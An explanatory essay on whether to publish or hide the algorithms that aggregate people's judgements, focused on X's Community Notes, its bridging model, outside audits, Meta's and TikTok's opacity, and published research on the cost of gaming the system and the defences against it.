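# Publishing or hiding the algorithm that combines people's judgements: Community Notes, spam filters and the setting of AI values

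## What exactly is published or kept secret?

Many online services use an algorithm to combine many people's judgements into one decision, such as whether a post carries a correction or an email goes to the junk folder. The operator can publish the algorithm so that outsiders can check it, or hide it so that it is harder to manipulate. The social network X publishes the algorithm and data for Community Notes, its programme in which volunteers write and rate short notes on misleading posts, "so anyone can audit, analyze or suggest improvements". Email spam filters, which learn partly from what users report as junk, are mostly secret. Google describes Gmail's filters only in general terms, as machine learning that draws on user feedback and various signals. *Gmail Filtering*, an article in the trade publication ClickZ, attributes the lack of detail to a wish to stop spammers from gaming the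 system. A developer faces the same choice when it uses many people's input to decide which values an AI model should follow.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's ratings, votes or statements into one score, ranking or text. Examples include a majority count and the statistical model behind Community Notes, which gives a note a high score when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Gaming means using knowledge of a rule to change its result without changing what the rule is meant to measure. A restaurant games a review ranking if it learns that only last month's reviews count and buys twenty of them, but not if it rises in the ranking by improving its food. One common tool for gaming is fake accounts (called Sybils in the technical literature), which one actor controls while posing as several people. An audit is a check by someone other than the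 operator. It can test whether the announced result follows from the announced rule or whether the rule does what the operator claims, and a system can pass one test and fail the other.

### The layers of disclosure

"Publishing the algorithm" is a loose phrase, because an operator has at least six things to decide about, and can decide each separately.

The easiest part to release is the rule in words, for example "a note appears if people with different viewpoints find it helpful". That is enough to debate whether the principle is good, but many different programs would fit the description. The source code shows exactly how the program works, except for its parameters, which include thresholds, the weights on different signals, and the numbers that a statistical model learns from past data. Two systems with identical code but different parameters can decide the same case in opposite ways.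 The operator can also publish or withhold the input data, meaning the actual votes or ratings, and the abuse defences, which detect or discount fake, coordinated or automated participants. Operators often treat these defences as separate from the aggregation rule, but they also determine whose votes count. Finally, the operator chooses when to release information. Data released two days late is nearly as good for an audit as live data, but much less useful to someone trying to steer a decision that is still open.

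Community Notes, which Mohammadi et al. (2026) describe as entirely open-source, comes close to releasing all six. X publishes the code, the documentation and a daily file of notes, ratings and contributor data. Its engineers develop the code internally and export a copy whenever they update the live scorer. Outsiders can test that copy by running it on the public data, which, according to X's *Open-source code* guide, gives scores and statuses that match the live system as of the date of the data. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., 2026), a study by Stanford researchers and members of the Community Notes team, explains that outsiders have no direct access to the learned parameters but can estimate them by rerunning the code on the ratings, which appear after 48 hours. The study lists the abuse defences separately from the core scoring model. These defences include a check for accounts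 that rate in step with one another, and X released the newest one as part of the open-source code. The study contrasts Community Notes with the recommendation systems of Netflix and Amazon, which give outsiders far less to work with.

An invented example shows how each layer is useful. A town holds an online vote on whether its library should open on Sundays. Of the 100 voters, 70 live north of the river and 30 live south of it. 63 people in the north and 15 in the south vote yes. The town's rule is that the proposal passes if at least 50% of the votes in each district are yes. Before the count, a filter removes ten votes that look fake, all of them yes votes from the south. That leaves 63 yes votes out of 70 in the north (90%) and 5 out of 20 in the south (25%), so the town announces that the proposal has failed.

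| What the town publishes | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The rule in words: "both districts have to support it" | Whether the principle seems fair | Everything about this result |
| The code, without the threshold | That the program tests both districts in the same way | The threshold, the votes and the result |
| All 100 votes, and nothing else | That 78 people said yes | Why a proposal with 78% support failed |
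| The code, the threshold and all 100 votes | That the south stands at 15 of 30, which is a pass and contradicts the announcement | Whether a filter removed votes or an official changed the result |
| All of that, plus the list of removed votes | That 5 of 20 is a fail, as announced | Whether the ten voters were fake |

A town that released its code, its threshold and every vote would have disclosed its aggregation rule completely, but a careful outsider would still suspect fraud. A list of the removed votes would let the outsider reproduce the result. To judge whether the ten voters were real people, the outsider would also need to see how the filter works, which is the information a forger would most want.

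Publishing one layer can also reveal another. Suppose the town hid the threshold but published the votes, and had no filter. If a proposal with 50% support in its weaker district passes and another with 48% fails, the threshold lies above 48% and no higher than 50%, and every further decision can narrow the range. The timing of publication matters too. Someone who knew the rule, the threshold and the running count after filtering could work out before the vote closed that ten more yes votes from the south would turn 5 of 20 into 15 of 30, and that another thousand from the north would make no difference.

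### Why cryptographers publish their designs

The standard argument for openness comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. The third concerns the key, a short secret value that correspondents share and use with the cipher. They must be able to remember it without notes and change it at will. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form of the principle, which is that a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that everything else, including the algorithm, counts as public knowledge.

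Kerckhoffs, a linguist who taught German in Paris, objected for practical reasons to relying on the secrecy of the tables, code dictionaries and devices that an army hands out to its officers. He argued that if many people hold such a system, the army may lose it in any engagement that one of them takes part in, even if nobody takes bribes. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida. An army needs one method for years and can't simply agree on a new one, as a few friends who exchange letters for a month can. Kerckhoffs therefore wanted the War Ministry to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were welcome to copy.

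Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, built the same assumption into a formal model in 1949. *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* treats a cipher as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each with a known probability of being used. The sender picks a key *i* and turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM, and the receiver, who has the same key, applies the inverse to recover M. The enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities, but not *i*. Cryptographers call the assumption that the enemy knows the system Shannon's maxim. Shannon thought it "pessimistic and hence safe", and also realistic in the long run, since a designer has to expect that the enemy will find the system out eventually.

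The opposite policy is called security through obscurity, which means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. A bank does this if its safe opens for anyone who knows about a hidden catch, but not if it only keeps the safe's combination secret.

One reason to prefer secret keys to secret designs is that the work needed to guess a key can be calculated. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, an influential 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses the example of a four-letter password. There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, which may be enough to stop someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a machine that tries a million a second can test them all in half a second. Testing every password of twelve random letters would take the same machine about three thousand years. Nobody can calculate how long a design will stay secret in the same way, because that depends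 on things like whether an employee reveals it.

The second reason to rely on a secret key rather than a secret design is that a key is easier to replace. Correspondents who lose a key can choose another, while the owner of a leaked design has to invent a new one, test it and get it to every user. Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget this part of his third requirement. Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys essential, but warned against counting on it in the confusion of a long military campaign.

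A public design also gets more scrutiny. Saltzer and Schroeder call the principle "open design", and point out that when the protection depends on the key, any number of reviewers and sceptical users can examine the mechanism without weakening it. Kerckhoffs describes how, one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, the French War Ministry received an enciphered dispatch while the head of its cipher office was away. The minister did not have the key, so he asked a staff officer to try to read the message without it, and the officer succeeded within a few hours. The ministry could have discovered this weakness before adopting the cipher by asking him to test it then.

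Obscurity still has some value, because an attacker who has to discover by experiment how a system works spends time and risks detection. The cryptographers object to systems that have no other protection.

### An aggregation rule has no obvious key

The argument is hard to apply to Community Notes or to the library vote, because it is unclear what the key would be. Shannon's model includes systems with a single fixed transformation, and so only one key. He calls them degenerate and notes that they have no secrecy, since the enemy and the intended receiver possess the same information. A public aggregation rule with public parameters is in much the same position, because the operator and the attacker compute the same result from the same ratings.

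The parameters are small and an operator can change them, but they make a poor secret key because changing them can change the decision. With a cipher, the receiver recovers the same message whichever key the sender picks. Community Notes typically displays a note when its score passes 0.40. If X drew a new secret threshold between 0.35 and 0.45 every week, someone trying to push a note over the line could no longer tell exactly how far to push. But an honest note with a score of 0.40 would appear one week and vanish the next for no reason to do with the note, and nobody outside X could check whether either decision was right. The learned parameters are no better as a key, since anyone with the code and the rating data can recompute them.

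The attackers are different as well. A cipher is meant to defeat people who don't hold the key. Saltzer and Schroeder already saw that this picture fits shared computers badly, because the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, which they called the biggest complication. With an aggregation rule, the attacker is normally a legitimate user, who rigs the result by contributing as everyone else does. The attack that Selvam and colleagues describe needs only accounts that rate notes, not a software bug. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which bad-faith raters making up 5–20% of the total could completely degrade the algorithm, depending on how polarised the other raters were. These percentages describe a model of the crowd rather than X's actual contributors, but the simulated attack also uses only ordinary ratings.

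It can even be unclear whether an attack has taken place. When an enemy reads a secret dispatch, the cipher has clearly failed. In the library vote, a northern campaigner who knows that both districts have to reach 50% has a reason to seek southern votes. She might knock on doors and persuade ten southerners, as the town hoped, or she might game the rule by registering ten southern accounts. The count is 15 of 30 either way, so the filter has to use other evidence to distinguish the two.

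This does not mean that operators should hide the rule. A secret aggregation rule has the weaknesses that Kerckhoffs complained of in secret designs. Every engineer who maintains it has to know it, and an operator who replaces it after a leak has to start deciding cases differently. Its results also reveal it, as the town's results revealed its threshold. Ciphers have this problem too. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another, has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, yet Shannon estimated that some fifty intercepted letters usually leave only one likely reading. Correspondents who fear that the enemy has intercepted enough letters can switch to a new key without losing anything, which the operator of a secret rule cannot do.

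The argument from scrutiny applies fairly well to aggregation rules, but the argument from the replaceable key does not, at least until someone finds something that could serve as the key in a system whose attackers are also its voters. Attackers must be unable to predict it, the operator must be able to replace it without changing what the rule stands for, and outsiders must be able to check the result while it stays secret. Secret abuse defences meet the second condition better than the third, as the ten missing votes show. Choosing at random whose ratings to ask for might do better.

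## How does Community Notes decide in public, and what have outsiders done with the code?

Community Notes has no secret key. Its designers looked for a rule that would still work even if every contributor could read it. Outsiders have been able to study the programme's notes and ratings since January 2021, when it began as a pilot called Birdwatch.

### How the model scores a note

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The program records these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0, as *Community Notes by X*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes. Each person rates only a small fraction of the notes, so a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note would be mostly empty. The program fits a statistical model to the cells that do hold a rating. For a rater *u* and a note *n*, the model is:

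predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The global mean, μ, reflects how generous raters are overall. The rater's leniency, iᵤ, is high for someone who marks almost everything as helpful, so that person's approval of a note counts for less. The rater factor, fᵤ, is a position on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor, fₙ, measures how strongly a note appeals to one end of that scale. Their product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note score, which represents the support left after the model accounts for generous raters and for people who approve of notes from their own side.

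The program estimates all these numbers from the ratings. It adjusts them together until the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large values, is as small as it can make it. This method is called regularised least squares. The same calculation produces the scale of viewpoints by placing people who have tended to agree about past notes near each other.

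So the scale does not have to be political. The Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, gives an outside expert's hypothetical example of a country clearly split between liberals and conservatives. If contributors there rate notes mainly by whether the post supports a particular football star, the model will learn that division instead, and will test for agreement between the star's fans and everyone else.

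As a toy example, suppose that every rater sits at either +0.4 or −0.4 on the scale, that the global mean and leniency add up to 0.3 for everyone, and that, unlike in the real model, there is no regularisation penalty. Scoring a note then means plotting its ratings against the raters' positions and drawing the best-fitting straight line. The note score is the height of that line at position zero, minus the baseline of 0.3.

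Note A has nine "helpful" ratings from people at +0.4 and one "not helpful" rating from a person at −0.4. The line rises from 0 at −0.4 to 1 at +0.4. Its height at position zero is 0.5, so the note's score is 0.2. Note B has five raters on each side, and four from each side find it helpful. Its line is flat at 0.8, so its score is 0.5.

| Note | "Helpful" at +0.4 | "Helpful" at −0.4 | Overall support | Line at zero | Score | Above 0.40? |
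|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 | Yes |
| A, with one more "helpful" from −0.4 | 9 of 9 | 1 of 2 | 91% | 0.75 | 0.45 | Yes |

In this simplified version, the score is the average of the two sides' support, minus 0.3, so the number of people on each side makes no difference. Another nine hundred "helpful" ratings from raters at +0.4 would leave Note A at 0.2, while one from a rater at −0.4 would lift it above the threshold.

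The penalty in the real model makes it harder for a few ratings to have such a large effect. Suppose the penalty on a note's score is three times the square of that score (an invented figure). Note B would then get 0.38 from its ten ratings and stay hidden. With twenty ratings in the same proportions, it would get 0.43 and appear.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) points out that X's documentation allows some tolerance below the 0.40 threshold. A note that is already showing stays up if its score slips to 0.39, but no lower. The code also contains several versions of the model, and the original and three major variants decide the status of 89.4% of notes. The abuse defences apply in addition to these rules.

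### Why the designers did not simply count votes

The pilot used a much simpler rule that counted a note as valid if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". That rule would have reversed both results in the toy example, passing Note A with 90% and failing Note B with 80%. It was tolerable because the pilot started with 500 people and its notes appeared only on a separate website.

*The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), a group interview with the team that built the system, explains why the rule had to change. Jay Baxter, who led the work on the algorithm, said that with open data and an open algorithm "you can't just naively add up the votes". As in the library vote, an organised group could see how many votes it lacked and supply them. The team therefore looked at algorithms with some resistance to manipulation. They spent a long time on variants of PageRank,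 Google's formula for ranking web pages, in which a link counts for more if it comes from a page that many others link to. They built several candidates, compared them on ratings from the pilot and some simulated attacks, and chose bridging because it did best. The interview gives no scores for the candidates, so readers have to rely on the team's account of how they ranked.

Openness also limited the data the algorithm could use. The team wanted it to run entirely on data that anyone could download, so it identifies people who usually disagree from their ratings of notes. It doesn't use the posts they like and share, although X has plenty of data on these. Baxter considers the ratings better evidence anyway, because a rating can put a note on display, which gives people a reason to rate according to their real views.

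The designers also said that X has no button for promoting or demoting a particular note, and that it had never changed the status of an individual note. They said the company could take down a note that broke the platform's rules, but if notes were going wrong it would switch off the whole system and fix it. This promise is worth much only because the system is open, which lets an outsider test part of it by running the code and looking for notes whose public status does not follow from their ratings. The test would not catch a company that left inconvenient ratings out of the file, just as nobody in the library example could tell from the published votes whether all the voters were real.

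### What outsiders have found

X publishes the notes, ratings, contributor data and history of each note's status in files that any registered X user can download. The code has an open-source licence, but rerunning the scoring takes more computing power than a laptop has. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues ran X's unmodified code on high-performance computers to get each note's final score. Reconstructing a note's score at every moment in its history would have taken several orders of magnitude more computing power than they had.

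Their recalculation revealed an anomaly among notes that scored below the threshold. Fewer than half of those with a final score between 0.35 and 0.38 had ever been displayed, compared with 77.9% of those between 0.39 and 0.40. The tolerance described in X's documentation explained the difference. On a closed platform, an outsider who noticed such a pattern could not have told whether it came from a technical rule or deliberate favouritism.

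Most research on the data examines whether the rule achieves its purpose, and the best-known result is that most notes never appear. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues started from all 2,750,917 notes written up to 1 June 2026 and found that about 10% were rated helpful, a share that had broadly declined since May 2024. The Express Tribune reported that an earlier study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which analysed 1.76 million notes from January 2021 to March 2025, found that more than 90% had never appeared.

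Baxter points out that many proposed notes are inaccurate or badly written and that a filter is supposed to stop them, so a low share is not in itself a fault. A study that the Oversight Board cites is more worrying. It looked only at misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note, and in 74% of those cases users never saw the note. But medical professionals who checked 205 notes about COVID-19 judged 97% of them accurate. Together these results suggest that the rule rejects many good notes in order to let few bad ones through, although the two samples cover different subjects.

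Researchers disagree more about speed. The Board quotes one analysis that found an average delay of 65.7 hours between a post and its note, and another that found 26 hours. The designers recalled a median of about five hours in the first days of the Israel-Hamas war. These figures may conflict less than they seem to, because an average can be far above a median when some notes arrive days late. The designers also object that counting individual notes leaves out copies. When a top contributor writes a note about a picture or video, X attaches it to every matching post, sometimes within minutes.

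Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found in the data that the top 1% of authors have written 36% of all helpful notes since 2024, and a handful of AI note writers now produce the majority of them. About 40,000 people write at least one note in a typical month, and 605,000 write or rate one. New authors are leaving sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

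One possible cause is that authors give up when their notes never appear. This is hard to test because people whose notes succeed probably differ from the rest in skill and commitment. The published threshold helps because whether a first note finishes just above or just below 0.40 is largely luck, so authors on either side should otherwise be similar. Comparing them, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, requires knowing both the threshold and the notes' scores. The researchers did this for first-time authors from January 2024 onwards, leaving out notes within 0.01 of the threshold because of the tolerance. Having a first note published raised the chance of writing a second by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.3 to +23.5, so the effect could be large or there could be none.

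Critics have been able to object to particular parts of the model as well as to its results. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) note in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives careful and careless raters the same influence once it has adjusted for ideology, and they propose a replacement. Experts who advised the Oversight Board objected to the single scale of viewpoints, which can miss divisions of religion, language or caste. If two large groups disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a minority, the model may count their agreement on a hostile note as common ground. The experts saw no technical reason why the model could not use several scales at once.

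*The trust consensus paradox*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's analysis of more than a year of X's data, argues that the features that make Community Notes transparent and credible also limit its effectiveness on polarising topics. That seems right about the demand for agreement, but it is not an argument against publishing the algorithm, because a secret bridging rule would also leave a post without a note whenever the two sides could not agree on one.

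X has accepted code from members of the public into the program that scores notes. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission based on X's data, says public complaints about slowness led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025. The timing fits, though the designers had been working on speed for years. Researchers have also made the data easier to use. Mohammadi et al., for example, released a cleaned dataset of the first four years along with their own code.

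### Meta and TikTok keep the data to themselves

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce community notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It built the system from X's open-source algorithm, whose licence allowed this without obliging Meta to publish its version or any data. Meta says it combines measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus" into one score and publishes a note when the score exceeds "a certain threshold". It told the Oversight Board that it could not say how many helpful ratings a note needs, because the algorithm is too complex for a single number. X's algorithm is also too complex for a single number, but X lets people run it.

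In a comment to the Board, DiResta and Mantzarlis (2025) listed what outsiders had been able to examine because of X's openness, including accuracy, political balance and attempts at abuse. They suspected that Meta's version gave consensus less weight than X's did, but Meta had offered only a very basic explanation of its algorithm and referred readers to a research paper by X.

Meta had asked the Board which countries, if any, to leave out when it took the programme abroad. Meta told the Board that it planned to publish downloadable data in the same categories as X. In the meantime it supplied overall figures in confidence, such as the number of notes written and the average time to consensus. The Board concluded that it could not analyse the successes, failures or impact of Meta's programme. It relied mostly on research about X, but warned that the two companies' platforms differ in size,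 users and how posts spread.

The evidence against Meta's plan came largely from files published by its competitor, X, and some of it has since weakened. The Board cited an earlier version of the study by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues for the claim that authors become discouraged when their notes go unpublished. Using data up to June 2026, the researchers now describe any such effect as unclear. X's openness made that correction possible. Nobody outside Meta can check its assurance that it has detected no gaming of its own programme, and the Board declined to treat Meta's safeguards as proven without data on how they work in practice.

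The Board asked Meta to release at least what X releases: the full text of all notes and where they apply, the ratings, the status histories, the enrolment records and users' requests for notes. But it made this request in its analysis, and its one numbered recommendation concerned the criteria for choosing countries. In *Community Notes PAO*, last updated on 5 June 2026, Meta responds to that recommendation with "implementing in part". On openness, Meta promises only to look for opportunities to share more details, and it doesn't mention downloadable data or give a date.

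In the same opinion, the Board warned that records of who writes and rates notes can reveal people's political opinions, which is dangerous where governments punish dissent. X's files identify contributors by codes instead of names, but anyone who runs the model gets an estimated viewpoint for each code. If someone connected a code to a person, the files would expose years of that person's judgements. This risk is a good reason to test the system's anonymity before publishing ratings from a repressive country, but a weaker reason to withhold the text of notes or to publish less about American contributors than X already does.

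In September 2026 Meta began testing the programme in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. No notes are visible during the test, and professional fact-checking continues for now. The Board again asked for transparency, regular reporting and access for researchers, according to OhMyGeek!'s *Las «Notas de la Comunidad» llegan a Latinoamérica en Instagram y Facebook* (2026). The International Fact-Checking Network objected to including countries such as Nicaragua, citing the arbitrary detention of dissidents there.

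Meta said in the announcement that its American programme had more than 1.4 million contributors and had produced more than 50,000 notes, and that over 200 million people had seen a note in July. The programme has grown since its first six months, when it published only about 900 notes, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. But Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that these totals do not show whether a few people write most of the notes, how long a note takes to appear, or which notes the algorithm rejected. Meta did say in September 2025 that it published about 6% of proposed notes, but outsiders cannot recalculate that figure or see whether it has changed. Meta has also not said what result would count as a failure of the Latin American test.

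Journalists have found partial ways round the lack of data. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. For the midterm elections, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, used the data feed behind Meta's public dashboard. The dashboard links to only forty-odd of the helpful notes from the previous 24 hours, but the feed appears to contain all of them. He collected 6,519 notes from the feed between 4 October and 3 November, about a quarter of them on American politics. Meta confirmed an average of 240 published notes a day, close to his count.

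This is useful work, but the feed contains only published notes. Without the rejected notes and the individual ratings, outsiders cannot tell whether the algorithm treats the two parties' voters alike or whether a group of accounts has been voting together. Meta could also close the feed at any time. The company declined to comment when Mantzarlis asked about its plans for sharing data.

TikTok has disclosed even less. Presser (2025), in *Testing a new feature to enhance content on TikTok*, announced a similar programme called Footnotes and described its ranking system as "inspired by the open-sourced system that other platforms use". The announcement does not mention releasing code or data. Engadget's *TikTok is adding Footnotes, its take on Community Notes* reports that TikTok planned to use its own algorithm instead of X's, so X's code is at best a rough guide to how Footnotes works.

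TikTok opened Footnotes to all its American users in the summer of 2025. Indicator's *I reviewed 100 of TikTok's Footnotes so you don't have to* found that at that point there appeared to be no list of footnotes, even of those that had passed. The reviewer had to open the rating screen and look at proposed footnotes one video at a time.

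## How much does published code help someone who wants to rig the result?

The files that let outsiders audit Community Notes also let them rehearse an attack on it. Selvam and colleagues estimated how much this helps in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. They calculated how few ratings a coordinated group would need to get a low-scoring note displayed, and what those ratings would cost. They disclose that four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at the AI company xAI and that the lead author is a former intern on the team. The study is therefore partly X's own account of the weaknesses in Community Notes and of how well it has dealt with them.

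### Accounts that only appear to disagree

Bridging prevents one side from winning by numbers alone, but the model infers a contributor's viewpoint only from past ratings. Someone who controls several accounts can give them different rating histories, so the model places them at different points on the viewpoint scale. If those accounts then all rate the same note as helpful, their agreement counts as support from people who usually disagree. Selvam and colleagues call this synthetic consensus.

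A description of the rule is enough to suggest how to rig the result, and even Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), a submission to the Oversight Board, gives one. X's published code and ratings allow a more precise attack, because an attacker can run the scoring program, find out where past raters and notes stand, and test a plan on a private copy.

X's 48-hour delay is a minor obstacle, because nobody outside X can yet calculate the positions of the newest notes. The researchers instead trained a small model to estimate a note's position from its wording, using notes written up to September 2024. When they tested it on notes from November 2024 to January 2025, its estimates were good enough for their purpose, so a month's delay would probably not have stopped them either.

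The ratings seem to help an attacker more than the code does. The code alone would reveal the scoring formula but not the contributors' viewpoints. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) used about 35 million public ratings to build their own model of those viewpoints, with 200 dimensions where X's model has one. An attacker with the ratings could likewise build a rough substitute for a hidden scoring program.

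For their main experiments, Selvam and colleagues used the 126.9 million ratings and 1.85 million notes that X had released by 29 January 2025. They added 100 invented accounts with 100 ratings each and reran the scoring. The invented accounts scored between −0.4 and +0.4 on the scale of viewpoints, while real contributors range from about −1 to +1. The researchers then counted how many extra ratings each note below the display threshold would need to reach it if the attacker always added the most effective rating. They left out notes more than two weeks old because X locks their status at that age.

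| Notes with a score below | Fewer than 10 ratings needed (accounts from −0.4 to +0.4) | Fewer than 10 ratings needed (accounts from −1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the display threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Each row includes the notes in the rows above it. The study's headline figure, that an attacker could lift up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold, comes from the right-hand column. It assumes accounts further from the centre than the simulated ones got. With the positions those accounts did reach, the figure is 7.0%. "Lower-quality" here only means low-scoring, and some low-scoring notes are accurate. The attack works best on notes already close to the threshold, and fewer than ten ratings were never enough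 to get a note displayed if raters had clearly rejected it. With the same method, a handful of ratings would also push many displayed notes below the threshold.

All these figures describe only the core scoring model. X runs further checks on top of it, and the study does not measure how many attacks they would stop. The calculation also leaves out the new ratings that a note attracts once it is displayed, which may take it down again. But the researchers added ratings one at a time and did not search for the best combination, so a cleverer attacker might need fewer ratings.

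### One-time costs and costs per note

Selvam and colleagues also estimated the price of manipulating a single note, using this formula:

cost = prediction model + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings needed × cost of casting a rating)

The prediction model costs almost nothing. Processing the text of every note would come to less than $20, and one commercial provider's free allowance covers it. An account needs a verified phone number, and the cheapest American prepaid plans cost $3 a month. A rating takes about ten seconds, which at California's minimum wage is worth five cents. For a note that needs ten ratings, with one account for each, the total is:

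$0 + (10 × 1 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $30.50

This figure is probably too low. An account must be six months old before it can rate, so an attacker who had to pay for the phone number throughout would spend $18 per account. Building a history of 100 ratings, as in the simulation, would add $5 of labour per account at the study's rate. That brings the total to $230.50, though automating the ratings would save most of the labour. A political campaign could easily afford either amount.

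In this model, publishing the code and data affects only the first term, the one-time cost of the prediction model. The researchers accept that X cannot raise this cost much without giving up its openness, so they look at the other terms. Stricter identity checks would make accounts more expensive but shut out some honest contributors. Puzzles that block automated voting would also slow everyone else down. A higher display threshold would mean an attacker needs more ratings, but it would also hide more good notes.

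They preferred to raise the number of accounts needed for each rating, which population sampling does. Contributors on X can rate any note, so an attacker can send all ten accounts straight to the target. But X also asks contributors to rate particular notes, through notifications and a feed called "Needs Your Help". Population sampling calculates a second score from only the ratings that X asked for. If this score differs too much from the one based on all the ratings, the note does not appear. People can still rate what they like, but the attacker now needs X to ask the attacker's accounts to rate the target note.

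Suppose X asks 1% of contributors about each note, which is the study's illustration and not a figure for the live system. An attacker then needs 1,000 accounts for ten of them, on average, to be among those asked:

$0 + (10 × 100 × $3) + (10 × $0.05) = $3,000.50

Even that gives the attacker only a slightly better than 50% chance that X will ask at least ten of the accounts. For a 95% chance, the attacker would need about 1,570 accounts, costing roughly $4,700. The calculation also assumes that ten fake ratings would tip the second score, but whether they would depends on how many honest people answer X's request.

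If X picks people at random to ask about each note, an attacker can read all the code and still not know whom X will ask. This population sampling comes close to giving Community Notes a replaceable key, which a public aggregation rule otherwise lacks, because X would draw a new sample for each note without changing the rule.

The same model can be used to compare sampling with secrecy. Suppose hiding the code and data forced an attacker to spend an extra $10,000 working out how the system scores notes. This figure is hypothetical, and for Meta it may be far too high, because anyone who has studied X's code already knows the algorithm Meta started from. The attacker pays it only once, so the cost per note falls as the attacker manipulates more notes.

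| Notes manipulated | Public code, no sampling | Secret code, no sampling | Public code, 1% sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.50 | $10,030.50 | $3,000.50 |
| 10 | $30.50 | $1,030.50 | $3,000.50 |
| 100 | $30.50 | $130.50 | $3,000.50 |
| 1,000 | $30.50 | $40.50 | $3,000.50 |

Secrecy protects better than sampling against someone who wants to manipulate three notes or fewer. For someone manipulating 100 notes, secrecy adds only $100 to the cost of each note, while sampling still adds $2,970. Attackers who shared or sold what they had learned would spread the cost of breaking the secret even further.

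Secrecy might also add a cost per note for the attacker that the table leaves out, because an attacker who could not calculate where accounts stood would waste some of them. But if this doubled the number of ratings needed from ten to twenty, the basic price would rise only from $30.50 to $61.

More seriously, the comparison assumes that the attacker needs new accounts for every note. If the attacker can reuse the same accounts all month, they become a one-time cost too. A thousand accounts would cost $3,000, which over 100 notes is $30 per note, plus fifty cents for the ratings. Sampling would then add less to the price of a note than the hypothetical $10,000 secret does. Sampling's advantage over secrecy therefore depends on whether X can detect accounts that repeatedly work together.

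X has several defences that bear on this:

- One looks for groups of accounts whose ratings match suspiciously often, and can discard those ratings or recalculate the scores without them. X extended it in May 2025 to catch coordination between people who write notes and people who rate them. According to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025), X said that this check works entirely on public data.
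- Another recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the note then scores too low, it has to gather more ratings. This catches accounts that an attacker uses very heavily.
- A third requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale. It does little against synthetic consensus, because the attacker's accounts already sit on both sides.

Selvam and colleagues argue that reusing accounts leaves an increasingly visible pattern. This is plausible for ten accounts that rate the same hundred notes, but less clear for an attacker with a thousand accounts under population sampling. X would ask a different handful of them about each note, so any two would rarely rate the same note and there would be little to correlate. They report no results for the two defences together.

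Prices may also fall. The Decoder reported the Oversight Board's warning that AI makes it easier to create and run large numbers of accounts. AI would save an attacker most of the work of building up rating histories, but it would not change the price of a phone number, the largest item in the $30.50.

### What happens when part of the crowd is hostile

An attacker might want to disable the whole system instead of promoting one note. Researchers at Indiana University tested this in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, published in November 2025. They invented 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, gave each note a true level of helpfulness, and generated 1.8 million ratings that matched the pattern of X's real data. Then they ran X's code on the ratings and checked whether it displayed the right notes.

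The code missed only 1.3% of the helpful notes when every rater rated every note. When most people rated few notes, which is more realistic, it usually missed more than 40%, even though all the raters were honest.

The researchers then added bad raters, who voted honestly on unhelpful notes but marked down helpful ones. These raters did not coordinate. When they made up about 12% of the crowd and always behaved this way, only unhelpful notes appeared.

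X has a filter that should prevent this by ignoring contributors if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match the status that notes eventually receive. The filter removed most of the bad raters while they were rare. But once their share rose above about 12%, they changed the statuses that the filter compares ratings with, so enough of their ratings matched for them to pass.

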